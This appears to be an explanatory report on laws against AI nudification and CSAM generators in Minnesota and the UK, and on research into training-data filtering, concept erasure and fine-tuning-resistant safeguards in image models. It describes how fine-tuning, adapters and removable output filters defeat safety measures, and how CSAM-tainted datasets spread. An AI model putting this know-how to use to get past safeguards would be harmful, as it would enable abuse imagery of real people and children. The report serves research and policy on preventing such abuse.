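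In November, while the appeal was still pending, *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) identified the company's state of mind as the issue the court may settle. If the Eighth Circuit requires proof that a company knew about the abuse or was careless about it, Minnesota could rewrite its law to resemble Texas's. A ruling that the state may not regulate the tool at all would be far more damaging and would threaten similar laws elsewhere.

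It is also unclear whom the pause protects. News reports describe the whole law as on hold, but xAI originally asked the district court to bar enforcement against xAI, so the attorney general might still be able to act against an ordinary undressing site. It is uncertain whether private suits can proceed, because the attorney general is the only defendant in the case.

### One setting, or a great many copies

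*Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the law had changed Grok in Minnesota by the time of the September ruling, before any appeal. xAI's witness had told the court that the company could switch off the image-editing feature selectively. This testimony helped the state because it made compliance look like a small burden and weakened the claim of irreparable harm.

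A developer of open weights can't turn off a feature in copies that people have already downloaded, even if a court orders it to stop its image editor from undressing anyone. A national block like Malaysia's or Indonesia's has the same limit, since it can cut off a service hosted abroad but not a model that is already on computers in the country.

xAI is also worth suing. Five children have brought a class action over images they say Grok made from their photographs, two Arkansas families have sued over images of their daughters, and a British member of parliament has sued over fake images of her. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. An anonymous person who uploads an adapter has probably set aside nothing, and a victim would have to find that person first.

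But central control also made the original damage possible. People install a model from a hub one at a time, whereas xAI gave all the users of a large social network an easy editing tool at once, with a button for publishing the result. xAI also decides when to turn the feature off and whether to turn it back on. While the appeals court's order lasts, Minnesota cannot use House File 1606 to hold xAI to the change it made there.

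A block on Grok also doesn't stop people from trying a nudification site or an open model instead, and a block by location may not stop users who disguise where they are. Nor can xAI delete the copies people have saved of pictures Grok has already made. One of the women who testified in February said she would have to tell future employers about the fake images of her, because she doesn't know where they are.

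## The United Kingdom's offences covering tools and model files

Two new British offences apply to any "thing", including "a program, information in electronic form and a service". A model or an adapter is information in electronic form, so the offences can cover the file itself, even if nobody has built a website around it. This wording largely avoids a problem with Minnesota's law and the European ban. It is unclear whether a file of weights counts as software under the first or as an AI system under the second.

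In the Crime and Policing Act 2026, Parliament created one offence covering tools for making child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and another covering tools for making fake intimate images of adults.

| | CSAM generators | Nudification tools |
|---|---|---|
| Making or adapting | Offence | Offence |
| Supplying or offering to supply | Offence | Offence |
| Possessing | Offence | No offence |
| Test of purpose | Someone made or adapted the thing for this use | A reasonable person would think so |
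| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| Where it applies | The whole UK | England and Wales |
| In force in December 2026 | Probably not | Yes, since 29 June |

### Tools for making CSAM

It was already illegal in the UK to make, possess or share CSAM, including AI-generated images, but the models used to generate it were legal. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet explains that offenders were training ordinary models on large collections of abuse images, or on pictures of one particular child, and selling the resulting models.

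Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for "creating, or facilitating the creation of," such images, or to possess or supply a thing made or adapted for this use. The word "facilitating" matters for adapters because the prosecution doesn't have to find a single file that can create the images on its own.

A person who makes or adapts a tool or model file commits an offence only if they do so for the forbidden use. Someone accused of possessing or supplying one has a defence if they can prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. A person also has a defence if they received one unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Other defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom.

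Most of the Act starts only when ministers set a date. In late August 2026 the official text still marked section 72 as not in force, and no later starting date seems to have been announced. If that is still so, England has banned tools for digitally undressing adults before banning models built to make child abuse images, although the abuse images used to train such a model and those it produces are already illegal.

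### Tools for undressing adults

The nudification offence came later in the bill's passage. The government announced it in December 2025, after a campaign by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds online CSAM and gets it removed. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers making, adapting, supplying or offering a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law* explains that such an image appears to be a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state.

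*Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) lists apps, websites, AI models and bots among the things the offence would cover. The two ministers wanted to target the people who design and supply the tools rather than those who use them, which explains why possession is legal. Users face separate offences of creating such an image without consent or asking someone else to create one, which took effect on 6 February under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. But on a plain reading, a user who trains an adapter at home to digitally undress a colleague also commits the tool offence, even if they never share the file, because they have made something for the forbidden use.

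The test of purpose is whether a reasonable person, "having regard to all the circumstances", would think that the accused made or supplied the thing as a generator of these images. A site owner who insists that the product is only a photo editor can therefore be convicted if its advertising and buttons suggest otherwise. The EU's intended-purpose test depends more on what the provider writes about the system.

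The offence covers a tool even if its maker intended it only for consenting adults, but the accused has a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using it without the consent of the person shown. As with the EU's exception for proven consent, asking the uploader to tick a box would probably not be enough. The steps need not have worked every time, so a careful company is safer here than in Minnesota.

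### How the offences apply to three kinds of file

The CSAM offence does not cover a general base model merely because it can produce illegal images. The Home Office promises that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and says that it targets people who optimise models for this use. The Act has no exemption for developers as such, so their protection comes entirely from the words "made or adapted". Because of those words, someone who downloads an unaltered general model and plans to make CSAM with it does not yet possess a forbidden generator, but will commit a different, long-established offence on making the first image.

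The nudification offence has a slightly different structure, which could matter a great deal for open models. It depends on the purpose for which someone supplies a thing, whether or not anyone has adapted it first. Suppose someone posts an ordinary open image editor to a group chat and recommends it for undressing classmates who are over eighteen. A reasonable person would probably say that they had supplied it as a generator of intimate images, even though the file is identical to the one the developer published for photo editing. The person who posted it can therefore commit an offence by supplying the same weights that the developer supplied lawfully.

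The developer's position is less certain if the editor undresses people when simply asked to. Most people would probably still think the developer supplied it for editing photographs. But "all the circumstances" could include the developer knowing about widespread abuse and publishing the model without any safeguard. If a court decided against the developer, the defence of reasonable steps would depend mainly on what the developer did before release.

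An adapter trained for the banned use is the clearest case. Whoever trains it commits an offence, and so does anyone who knowingly shares it. A person who only downloads it commits an offence if the adapter is for CSAM, but not if it is for undressing adults.

An adapter that reproduces a named actress's likeness, like those that Civitai deleted, is harder to classify because it also has lawful uses. A court would have to look at its description, its training pictures and where its maker posted it. Posting it on a forum for sexual deepfakes would be strong evidence of its purpose.

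The maker of a general-purpose adapter, such as one that improves skin texture, commits neither offence if a stranger uses it to make a fake nude. The stranger is liable for the image and may also be liable for the tool. Permanently merging the adapter into a base model to undress people creates a new file for that purpose, which seems to count as adapting a thing. It is less clear whether loading the adapter for a few minutes would count.

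### What a model hub has to do

Like the EU's Digital Services Act, both offences protect a host that doesn't know what a user has stored, as long as it promptly removes a forbidden generator once it finds out. A convincing report that an adapter is made to undress people would give a hub a strong reason to remove the file, because leaving it up could make the hub a supplier. EU law gives the hub a weaker reason, since the adapter itself may not be illegal content.

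The Act expressly covers conduct abroad by UK nationals and by companies incorporated in the UK. Directors and managers who consent to their company's offence also commit it. These provisions are useful against British companies with customers elsewhere, such as the one that Australia's regulator pursued. It is less clear how far the offence covers a foreign company that sends a file to someone in England, and even if it does, a prosecutor would have to bring the company before a UK court.

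### Why testing a model needed a legal exception

If a developer tests whether a model can make CSAM by asking it to, and the model complies, the developer has made an illegal image. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, wrote that the law blocked companies from running such tests or exposed them to significant legal risk, so they could not find out when their safeguards failed. Researchers can test nudification tools on a picture of an adult who doesn't exist, but they can't use invented children to test for CSAM because realistic images of them are also illegal.

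Sections 111 and 112 of the Act let the government create defences for authorised testers, so that they can examine whether a model was built to produce illegal material or whether an ordinary model can be made to produce it. The government can attach conditions, charge fees and create fines for breaches. According to *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the testers could include AI developers and charities such as the IWF, and a group of experts would help design rules to prevent illegal images from leaking and to look after the people who have to see them.

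These powers have been in force since 29 June, but they protect nobody until the government makes regulations and authorises someone. It is not clear that it has done either. A tester can have a defence only for listed offences, which include possessing or adapting a CSAM generator and creating a fake intimate image of an adult, but not making a nudification tool. A researcher who fine-tunes a model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed would have to rely on a reasonable person recognising this as research. Ministers can add offences to the list, and it would be sensible to add making a nudification tool.

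Testing is also voluntary, so although developers gain a lawful way to check a model before releasing it, they can still release it without checking. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more. An amendment recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026) would have required providers of online services to assess the risk of people using them to create CSAM, and to report any risk to the authorities within two working days. Section 72 as passed does not include this duty.

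### What the Internet Watch Foundation has found

The IWF acted on 426 reports of AI-generated CSAM between January and October 2025, more than double the 199 in the same months of 2024. Each report is a web page, which can contain any number of images. The number of individual images and videos fell over the same period, from 6,459 to 5,560, so the average page held about 13 items instead of 32. But the number in Category A, which covers the worst abuse, rose from 2,621 to 3,086.

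AI-generated abuse videos increased much faster than images. The National Crime Agency (2026) reports that the IWF identified 3,443 of these videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. About 65% of them were in Category A, compared with 43% of the videos made without AI. The IWF (2026) found more AI-generated images in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

Most of these figures count output without identifying the model that produced it. The best evidence about tools comes from individual discoveries that the Home Office cites. In 2023 the IWF found a guide, widely shared on the dark web, to making CSAM with a mainstream image model, and another guide to training a model on one's own collection of abuse images. It also found an anonymous web page with links to models of 128 named victims. People were therefore sharing the kind of file that section 72 covers, and a single page could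 expose 128 children to new images of their abuse. But these discoveries don't show what proportion of the 3,443 videos came from specially trained models.

Evidence about nudification tools is more limited. In the first nine months of 2025, children and young people sent 846 confirmed reports of sexual images of themselves to Report Remove, a service that the IWF runs with the helpline Childline. According to the IWF's *AI nudification app ban and on-device protections for children welcomed* (2025), 161 of these reports, or 19%, involved some manipulation. The figure includes ordinary photo editing, so nudification tools were involved in at most 19% of the reports. It also leaves out children who don't know that a fake image of them exists.

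### Finding the file and proving its purpose

A model on a private computer can stay hidden, unlike a website that has to attract customers. The Act lets border officers make travellers unlock their devices if there is reasonable suspicion that the devices hold CSAM. Officers can then run a scan that takes about 15 seconds and compares the contents with a police database of known images. The Home Office acknowledges that the scan cannot detect new material. The scan would therefore miss newly generated images, and it doesn't look for models.

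The scan might still catch someone who trained a model on existing abuse images and kept those images on the same device, but it would not catch someone who had only downloaded the finished adapter. Police could in principle add the digital fingerprints of known models to their database, much as a journalist used fingerprints to trace Civitai's deleted files. But retraining a model or merging it with another changes the fingerprint, so this would work best against people who have not changed the file.

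Police who have the file may still struggle to prove what it was for. Running the model shows what it can do, but a general model may be able to do the same. A cautious maker can also delete the training pictures, give the file a dull name and describe it as an art model, so messages between the people who shared it may be more useful evidence.

The government says the purpose requirement for CSAM generators is deliberately narrow, to separate offenders who optimise models for abuse from developers whose models they misuse. This should reassure developers who fear prosecution, but it doesn't make the purpose easier to prove. The reasonable-person test in the nudification offence does make proof easier, because prosecutors don't have to show what the maker privately intended. The test will work well against a site with an "undress" button, but less well against an unlabelled file.

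Courts have had little time to interpret this test because the offence is just over five months old. The Home Office published its guide for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), only in October. The police's record on intimate image abuse itself is also discouraging. Refuge's *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates* describes women who received inadequate responses when they reported it.

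## What developers filter before they release weights

The British offences mostly don't apply to the developer of a general model, even though the developer's decision about what to release is the only one that affects every copy. After release, the developer can no longer change them all, so a safeguard has to be in the weights to last.

Developers can alter a finished model to suppress an ability, but the more direct method is to filter unwanted pictures out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn from them. Stable Diffusion is a useful example because its versions had very different filters.

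### The first versions of Stable Diffusion

OpenAI had been cautious with its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022. It kept the weights on its own servers, filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and checked the results. Researchers got some sexual images past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used the model to make non-consensual intimate images of particular people on a large scale.

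Four months later the startup Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights. The training pictures came from LAION-5B, a public list of 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the web, many of them pornographic. Stability AI included a licence and a filter to block explicit output, but anyone who downloaded the model could turn the filter off.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 caused the most trouble. Runway created it with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), and Stability AI maintains that it did not release that version. In the public thread *🚩 Report : Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face marked Runway's page as having disputed ownership and asked both companies to explain. When companies develop a model together, more than one may be able to release it, so a careful partner can't always prevent that.

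### Version 2 and its users

In November 2022 Stability AI published Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it had trained from scratch on a filtered part of LAION-5B. The filter was a classifier, a program that scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be sexual. Stability AI discarded every picture that scored above a cut-off, which Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives as 0.1. That is very strict, because if the scores were accurate probabilities, the filter would discard a picture with an 85% chance of not being sexual.

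*Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology* (Meyer, 2022) reports that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users the company had to stop the model from generating either children or pornography. Many users called the filter censorship, and one group began planning to raise money for unrestricted models, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Mostaque replied that people could put sexual content back by fine-tuning, and that adding content to a model was much easier than removing it. This fairly answered the charge of censorship, but it also meant that the safeguard was weak.

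The filter also discarded many ordinary pictures of people. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledged that it had "dramatically cut down on the number of people" in the data, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of them. The company therefore loosened the filter for version 2.1, which it said was better at anatomy and hands. According to Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, version 2.1 was trained for 210,000 extra steps, and the filter's cut-off for the last 155,000 was 0.98, so a picture that scored 0.9 would have stayed in.

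Later figures give a rough idea of how much material a cut-off removes. LAION (2024), the nonprofit behind the dataset, published a version without most of the sexual images, using a cut-off of 0.45 that removed about 3% of the links, or 176 million. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of fast image models, used a cut-off of 0.2 on a smaller LAION collection and removed just under 10%. The two collections differ, so these figures aren't directly comparable. Most of the removed images show people, so a filter that removes 3% of all images can remove a much larger share of the ones from which a model learns anatomy.

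### Abuse images in LAION-5B

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) found many hundreds of known abuse images in LAION-5B by comparing digital fingerprints of its pictures with databases of CSAM. Thiel also used classifiers and searches for similar pictures to find new candidates, many of which outside organisations then verified. LAION puts the number of live links in the report at 1,008.

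LAION withdrew the dataset immediately, but other people had already downloaded the images. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that an open dataset is hard to clean when no central authority hosts the images. A developer who tries to recall a model has the same problem.

In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned list. It had checked the links against more than 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, including the original 1,008. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But it is an upper bound only for material those organisations already knew about, since fingerprints can't be used to find abuse images that nobody has reported.

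Nearly all the matches had scored above 0.95 on the classifier for sexual content, so version 2.0's strict filter had probably excluded most of this material a year before Thiel reported it.

In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), the child-safety organisation Thorn considered the older model, version 1.5, a uniquely high risk. This was partly because its training data contained CSAM, and partly because it had learned from sexual images of adults alongside ordinary images of children. The second reason is probably more important, because only about one in six million training images was a known abuse image, while sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children were both common.

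### Withdrawing version 1.5

Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION announced its cleaned dataset. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. A few days earlier, a Berkeley researcher had asked the company why the model was still public. Thiel wanted developers to withdraw all such "tainted models".

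By then people had been copying the file for almost two years. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had told Fortune (2023). Thorn's case study, published three months after the withdrawal, found that models based on version 1.5 were still the most popular way to make CSAM in dark-web communities. Offenders used variants further trained on adult pornography.

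More than a year after the model's official withdrawal, anyone could still get it from Hugging Face. In April 2025, Hugging Face listed 3.77 million downloads for a copy on another account, and that November it listed 2.36 million. The page doesn't label the period, but these are probably recent downloads, since a running total can't fall. The count for the inpainting version fell much further, from 3.31 million to 476,000. Most of these downloads may be for lawful uses, and software can download the same file repeatedly.

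### What a filtered model can still make

To stop a model from making nude deepfakes, a developer would have to remove all nudity from the training data. Removing only existing deepfakes would achieve very little, because diffusion models can combine things they have only seen separately. A model that has learned from pictures of giraffes and pictures of raincoats can draw a giraffe in a raincoat. In the same way, it can combine a user's photograph with what it has learned about unclothed bodies.

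*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tests a related approach, removing images of children from the training data so that the model can't combine children with sexual content. The researchers could not lawfully test for CSAM, so they tested whether the models could draw a child wearing glasses, with the glasses standing in for the sexual content.

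The researchers first compared more than 20 ways to detect children in captioned pictures. The best found 94% of the children but flagged 35% of the pictures that showed only adults. Used as a filter on a dataset of 2.3 million images, it removed 27% of the pictures, although only about 7% showed children. It still missed at least 9,800 pictures of children in that dataset and more than 500,000 in a second dataset of 34 million images.

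They then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of each dataset and kept everything else the same, so any difference in the output came from the filter. Human raters judged the pictures. If each attempt has a chance r of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

and the researchers calculated how many attempts it takes for this to reach 95%. The filtered models needed 12 attempts with the smaller dataset and 9 with the larger one. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 22% to 24% each time, which would hardly discourage a person who can generate a picture in seconds.

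The filter made raters much less confident that the pictures showed a child, and the children in the pictures they did accept looked about seven years older than those from the unfiltered models. But brief fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children removed most of the difference, and the age gap shrank to about three years. The model trained on the smaller dataset then needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other needed no extra attempts.

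A better detector would help only against people who use the model without modifying it. Creţu and colleagues simulated a perfect filter by testing an old version of Stable Diffusion on a Pokémon character released after the model was trained. No request produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures, 87 out of 100 images it generated showed the character wearing glasses.

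One study concludes that filtering offers "no protection to open-weight models". That is true against someone who is willing to fine-tune a model or can download an adapter from someone who already has, but filtering offers some protection against a person who types a request into an unmodified model and gives up when the result is poor. The experiment tested what people can do with a filtered model and did not measure how many would make the effort.

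The results also may not apply exactly to nudity. Glasses are simpler than sexual content, and the test models were much smaller than commercial ones. Nudity could be harder to filter than images of children, which the researchers chose partly because children are easier to define. Other researchers have generated sexually explicit images with version 2 of Stable Diffusion, despite its strict filter.

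Removing one subject from the training data also affects others that appear with it. In the models trained on the larger dataset, which contained only pictures with faces, filtering out children made playgrounds harder to generate, and requests for a mother produced older-looking women. A nudity filter would presumably also worsen medical illustrations and classical art, as well as the anatomy that Stability AI's users complained about.

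### Whether developers' choices explain later abuse

In a December 2025 study, Kamachee and colleagues argue that a company foreseeably contributes to abuse it could have reduced if it releases a realistic video model with open weights but without effective filtering or later safeguards. They say much the same of hubs that don't moderate the models they host.

They studied ten popular families of open-weight video models. For each family, they counted search results in three general and three sexual communities on Reddit, then divided its share of the results in the sexual communities by its share in the general ones. A ratio above 1 means people discuss those models disproportionately for sexual content. Alibaba's Wan had 40% of the results in the sexual communities and 16% in the general ones, a ratio of about 2.5. The researchers also searched Civitai and an archive of its models, and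 read what each developer had published about safeguards.

Four of the ten technical reports mention filtering the training data, each in less than a paragraph. Comparing this with the Reddit ratios shows a weak pattern.

| Developer's technical report | Ratio below 0.1 | Ratio from 0.1 to 1 | Ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions data filtering | 3 models | None | 1 model |
| Doesn't mention it | 2 models | 3 models | 1 model |

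If filtering made no difference, at least three of the four filtered models would still land in the lowest group by chance about a quarter of the time. The exception, Wan, also weakens the evidence that filtering works, because it has the highest ratio of all the models. Wan's developer, Alibaba, reported scoring all its training data for sexual content and filtering it, but gave no cut-off and didn't answer the researchers' questions. The filter may have been weak, or it may have been strong and users undid its effect by fine-tuning the model.

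The ratios also vary by source. One model's ratio was 0.04 on Reddit and 2.33 on Civitai and the archive. The search results cover sexual content in general rather than NCII specifically, and much of that content may show invented people.

The comparison between versions of Stable Diffusion looks far more dramatic. Searches on Civitai for three sexual terms returned at least 179,345 images for version 1 and only 128 for version 2, a difference of 1,400 times. But version 1 was also much more popular for everything else, and the researchers' counts of fine-tuned models make it possible to separate the two effects. Version 1 had 37,075 sexual models against 186 for version 2, or 199 times as many. The ratios of sexual to ordinary models were 0.49 and 0.20, which implies about 75,700 ordinary models for version 1 and 930 for version 2. So

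199 ≈ 81 × 2.45

where 81 is the difference in general popularity and 2.45 is the extra tendency towards sexual content.

The filter may also explain part of the 81, since some users left version 2 because it couldn't make nudes and others because it drew people badly. But Stability AI had replaced the component that interprets written requests too, and Mostaque blamed that change for the poorer imitations of celebrities and artists. Those losses would have driven users away even without a filter. The count includes version 2.1, which had a loose cut-off, so the figures don't isolate the effect of strict filtering.

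These data therefore show an association. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that they could not directly analyse how safeguards affected later harm, because developers disclosed so little. Their claim that the abuse was foreseeable is better supported, since it doesn't depend on the size of the effect. By 2025 any developer could see what people had done with Stable Diffusion. The experiments by Creţu and colleagues provide some of the missing causal evidence, and suggest that filtering alone has a real effect that is easy to reverse.

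### What developers disclose

Outsiders have difficulty checking a developer's claims when its training data is secret. Kamachee and colleagues contacted ten video developers, and only the makers of CogVideoX replied. They said they had filtered an unspecified amount of sexual material and tested the model's capabilities. None of the ten reported testing what their model could do after someone had fine-tuned it for abuse.

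Disclosure shows little sign of improving in 2026. *Haste Makes Waste?*, published in October, says that the makers of image models usually don't disclose details of their training data. This is a comment in a technical appendix, not a survey, so some developers may well disclose more. For version 2 of Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, the developer named the dataset and the classifier and gave the exact cut-off, which is still a good standard for an open release.

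### The least careful developer

The obvious objection to filtering is that it fails if even one developer releases an unfiltered model. People who want to make abusive images need only one capable model, and they already have Stable Diffusion 1.5. A developer who filters strictly will annoy lawful users and lose some of them to a competitor, without stopping the abusers.

Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it. They argue that most people use a model that is good, easy to install and well supported by guides and adapters, rather than searching for the least restricted one, and that early choices by major developers shape what a community builds on. In the Reddit data, two of the ten video model families accounted for 86% of the sexual results. If so few models matter, better decisions by a few companies could make abuse considerably harder.

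But concentration doesn't show what would have happened if those companies had filtered well. Some users would have moved to the next-best unfiltered model, and others would have fine-tuned the filtered one. The benefit of filtering depends on how much worse or less convenient those alternatives are. The history of version 1.5 also partly supports the objection. Offenders still preferred it two years after its release, when newer models made better pictures, because it could do what they wanted and others had already adapted it.

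The case for filtering new models is stronger for video than for still images. Old image models can already make convincing fake nudes, so filtering next year's model will mostly deny abusers an improvement they don't need. Open video models are still improving quickly, so abusers who have to stay with an older one give up more. Even with video, one person can fine-tune a filtered model and share the adapter with thousands of others, so the filtering stays effective for longer if hubs refuse to host the adapter.

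A developer can also release a model in stages. Kamachee and colleagues recommend that a company first offer the model through its own servers, then let customers fine-tune it there, and publish the weights only after seeing how people misuse it. Some image editors on Hugging Face undressed a woman on a plain request, and a few weeks of monitored use would probably have exposed the problem while the developer could still fix it. Running such a service costs money, which a large company can afford more easily than a university group.

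Commercial incentives still favour less careful developers. Stability AI loosened its filter within weeks of the complaints, and most of the people a filter protects are not the company's customers. Kamachee and colleagues point to the Arkansas law as one way to change this, because it lets the state's attorney general sue a developer whose image generator lacked reasonable safeguards and was used to make unlawful deepfakes. A developer that had kept a record of its filter and tested the result could use both as evidence in court.

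## Safeguards built to survive fine-tuning

Filtering the training data of an existing model would require training it again from scratch. The developer can instead put a filter around the model, train it to refuse, or change its weights so that it can no longer make the unwanted pictures. Fine-tuning can undo a change to the weights, and researchers have been trying since at least 2023 to build safeguards that survive it.

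### Why a filter or a refusal offers so little

An output filter like Stable Diffusion's is a separate program, so anyone who runs the model at home can leave it out. *HOSE* (2026), a paper on erasing concepts, calls such filters "surface-level patches". It applies the same label to the data cleaning behind Stable Diffusion 2.0, which seems unfair, because cleaning the data affects every copy of the weights.

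A refusal is harder to remove because the developer trains it into the weights. But that training mostly changes how a model responds to requests and leaves much of what it has learned intact. The evidence comes mainly from language models. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a small amount of fine-tuning on harmful examples undid the safety training, and others in which even harmless fine-tuning weakened it.

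A plain diffusion model only produces pictures, so it can't refuse in words. The closest equivalent is to train it to draw something else when a request mentions the blocked subject, which is roughly what concept erasure does.

### Concept erasure

Concept erasure has two goals, which *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) sets out: the model should stop producing the concept when a request calls for it, and should draw everything else as well as before. The best-known method is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from 2023. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) describes ESD's technique, negative guidance, as the prevailing approach. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, use a version of it in a newer method called SHACE. Slightly simplified, their training objective is

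L = ‖ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε*‖²

ε* = ε₀(x_t, ∅) − λ[ε₀(x_t, c) − ε₀(x_t, ∅)]

As in ordinary training, x_t is a picture with noise mixed in, and the network estimates the noise. The other terms mean the following:

- ε₀ is the estimate from the original model, which stays fixed throughout.
- ε_θ is the estimate from the copy that the developer is changing.
- c is a request for the blocked concept, and ∅ is an empty request.
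- The square brackets contain the difference that the request makes to the original model's estimate. This difference steers the picture towards the concept.
- λ is a positive number that sets how hard to steer the other way.
- ε* is the resulting target, and L is the squared gap between the copy's estimate and that target. Training makes this gap as small as possible.

Suppose that at one point in the picture, the original model estimates the noise as 0.5 with an empty request and 0.8 with a request for the concept, a difference of 0.3. If λ is 1, the copy's target is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the copy learns to move away from the concept by as much as the original moved towards it.

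A model that has had one concept erased still retains much about related ones. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that has lost "nudity" but kept "skin", which makes nudity easier to relearn. A developer could try to erase skin as well, but the model would then be bad at drawing people. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* attributes the limits of erasure to this kind of overlap.

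### Harmless fine-tuning can bring the concept back

Fine-tuning can bring back an erased concept even when nobody intends it to. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from two versions of Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the models on seemingly unrelated pictures, and some of the concepts came back. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reported the same problem with nudity and violence. A hobbyist who teaches an erased model a new drawing style could therefore unknowingly publish a file that makes nudes again.

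*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022. It fine-tuned each erased model on ordinary captioned photographs and measured how much harmful output returned. On its robustness score, where higher is better, the methods ranged from 0.149 to 0.980. The best method, RECE, dropped to 0.605 when the captions were in Arabic. Fine-tuning on the ordinary photographs improved picture quality for all eleven, so someone who checked only picture quality would have thought it was a success.

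These scores are useful mainly for ranking the methods, because they are hard to convert into a number of harmful pictures. Under the published formula, a model whose safety did not change would score 0.5. Some methods score close to 1 even though they produced hardly any harmful pictures to begin with and so had almost no room to improve.

SHACE is designed to make erasure survive this kind of fine-tuning. A diffusion model contains many attention heads, small components that help connect the words of a request with parts of the picture. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes some heads much less than others. If a developer stores the erasure in these stable heads, later fine-tuning seems to pull them back towards their original behaviour. SHACE therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads alone and makes its changes elsewhere.

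In the main experiment, the researchers erased the concept of a gun from the models, then taught them to draw a particular dog from four photographs. On the basic test, the share of attempts that produced a gun rose from 2% to 24% with ESD and from 0% to 6% with SHACE. On a harder test, which used requests designed to defeat erasure, it rose from 20% to 51% with ESD and from 10% to 16% with SHACE.

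The explanation is less convincing than the results. When Li and colleagues protected 30 random heads instead, success on the basic test rose only from 2% to 4%, and when they protected the 30 least stable heads, it rose from 0% to 4%. With no heads protected, it reached 34%. Protecting some heads clearly helps, but it seems to matter less which ones. Choosing the stable heads made more difference on the harder test, where success with random heads ended at 42%, though most of the gap between random and stable heads existed before fine-tuning.

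Li and colleagues also acknowledge that neither SHACE nor any similar method offers a general guarantee against someone who deliberately teaches the model the erased concept. A person who wants to make nudification software would retrain the model in this way.

### Immunisation against harmful adaptation

Immunisation aims to make deliberate relearning fail. The developer changes the weights so that they are a bad starting point for learning the blocked subject but still a good one for everything else. *IMMA* (2023) set this out for image models as a contest between two parties:

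choose θ to maximise L(θ, φ*), where φ* is the φ that minimises L(θ, φ)

Here θ stands for the weights the developer releases, φ for whatever a user changes or adds afterwards, such as an adapter, and L for the model's error on pictures of the blocked concept. The developer has to move first, and looks for a θ that keeps L large even when the user picks the φ that minimizes it.

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) found in *GIFT* that IMMA stopped Stable Diffusion 1.5 from relearning explicit content but also damaged the model's ability to learn anything else. People would have little reason to use such a model, and the safeguard would have no effect if everyone kept using the previous version.

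GIFT, the proposed alternative, switches between two kinds of training. One is ordinary training on safe pictures, which maintains quality. The other makes the model worse at the blocked pictures and pushes the network's internal values for those pictures towards random noise. The push towards noise matters because a model can fail to draw something while its middle layers still hold most of the information it would need, and fine-tuning could then restore the ability quickly.

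To test GIFT, Abdalla and colleagues fine-tuned the protected model on explicit pictures for up to 2,500 steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights). The model still produced noise or failed pictures, while a model protected only by ESD could soon make explicit pictures again. In a separate test, GIFT blocked Van Gogh's style completely until about step 600. After that, the model could imitate the paintings in the training set but could not paint a cat in the same style.

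The result for explicit content is encouraging, but the main evidence is a set of sample pictures, and the pictures used to attack the model came from the same collection as those used to protect it. Abdalla and colleagues say that GIFT handles only one concept at a time, may worsen safe pictures that resemble the blocked ones, and doesn't guarantee full immunity.

*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* describes a safeguard against retraining a model on nudity. If someone tries, related harmless concepts such as skin are supposed to "self-destruct", leaving the model bad at drawing bodies. The researchers tried this on an early Stable Diffusion and on SDXL, a larger successor. The safeguard could presumably also affect an artist or a medical illustrator with a lawful reason to train on nudes.

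### Tamper-resistant training

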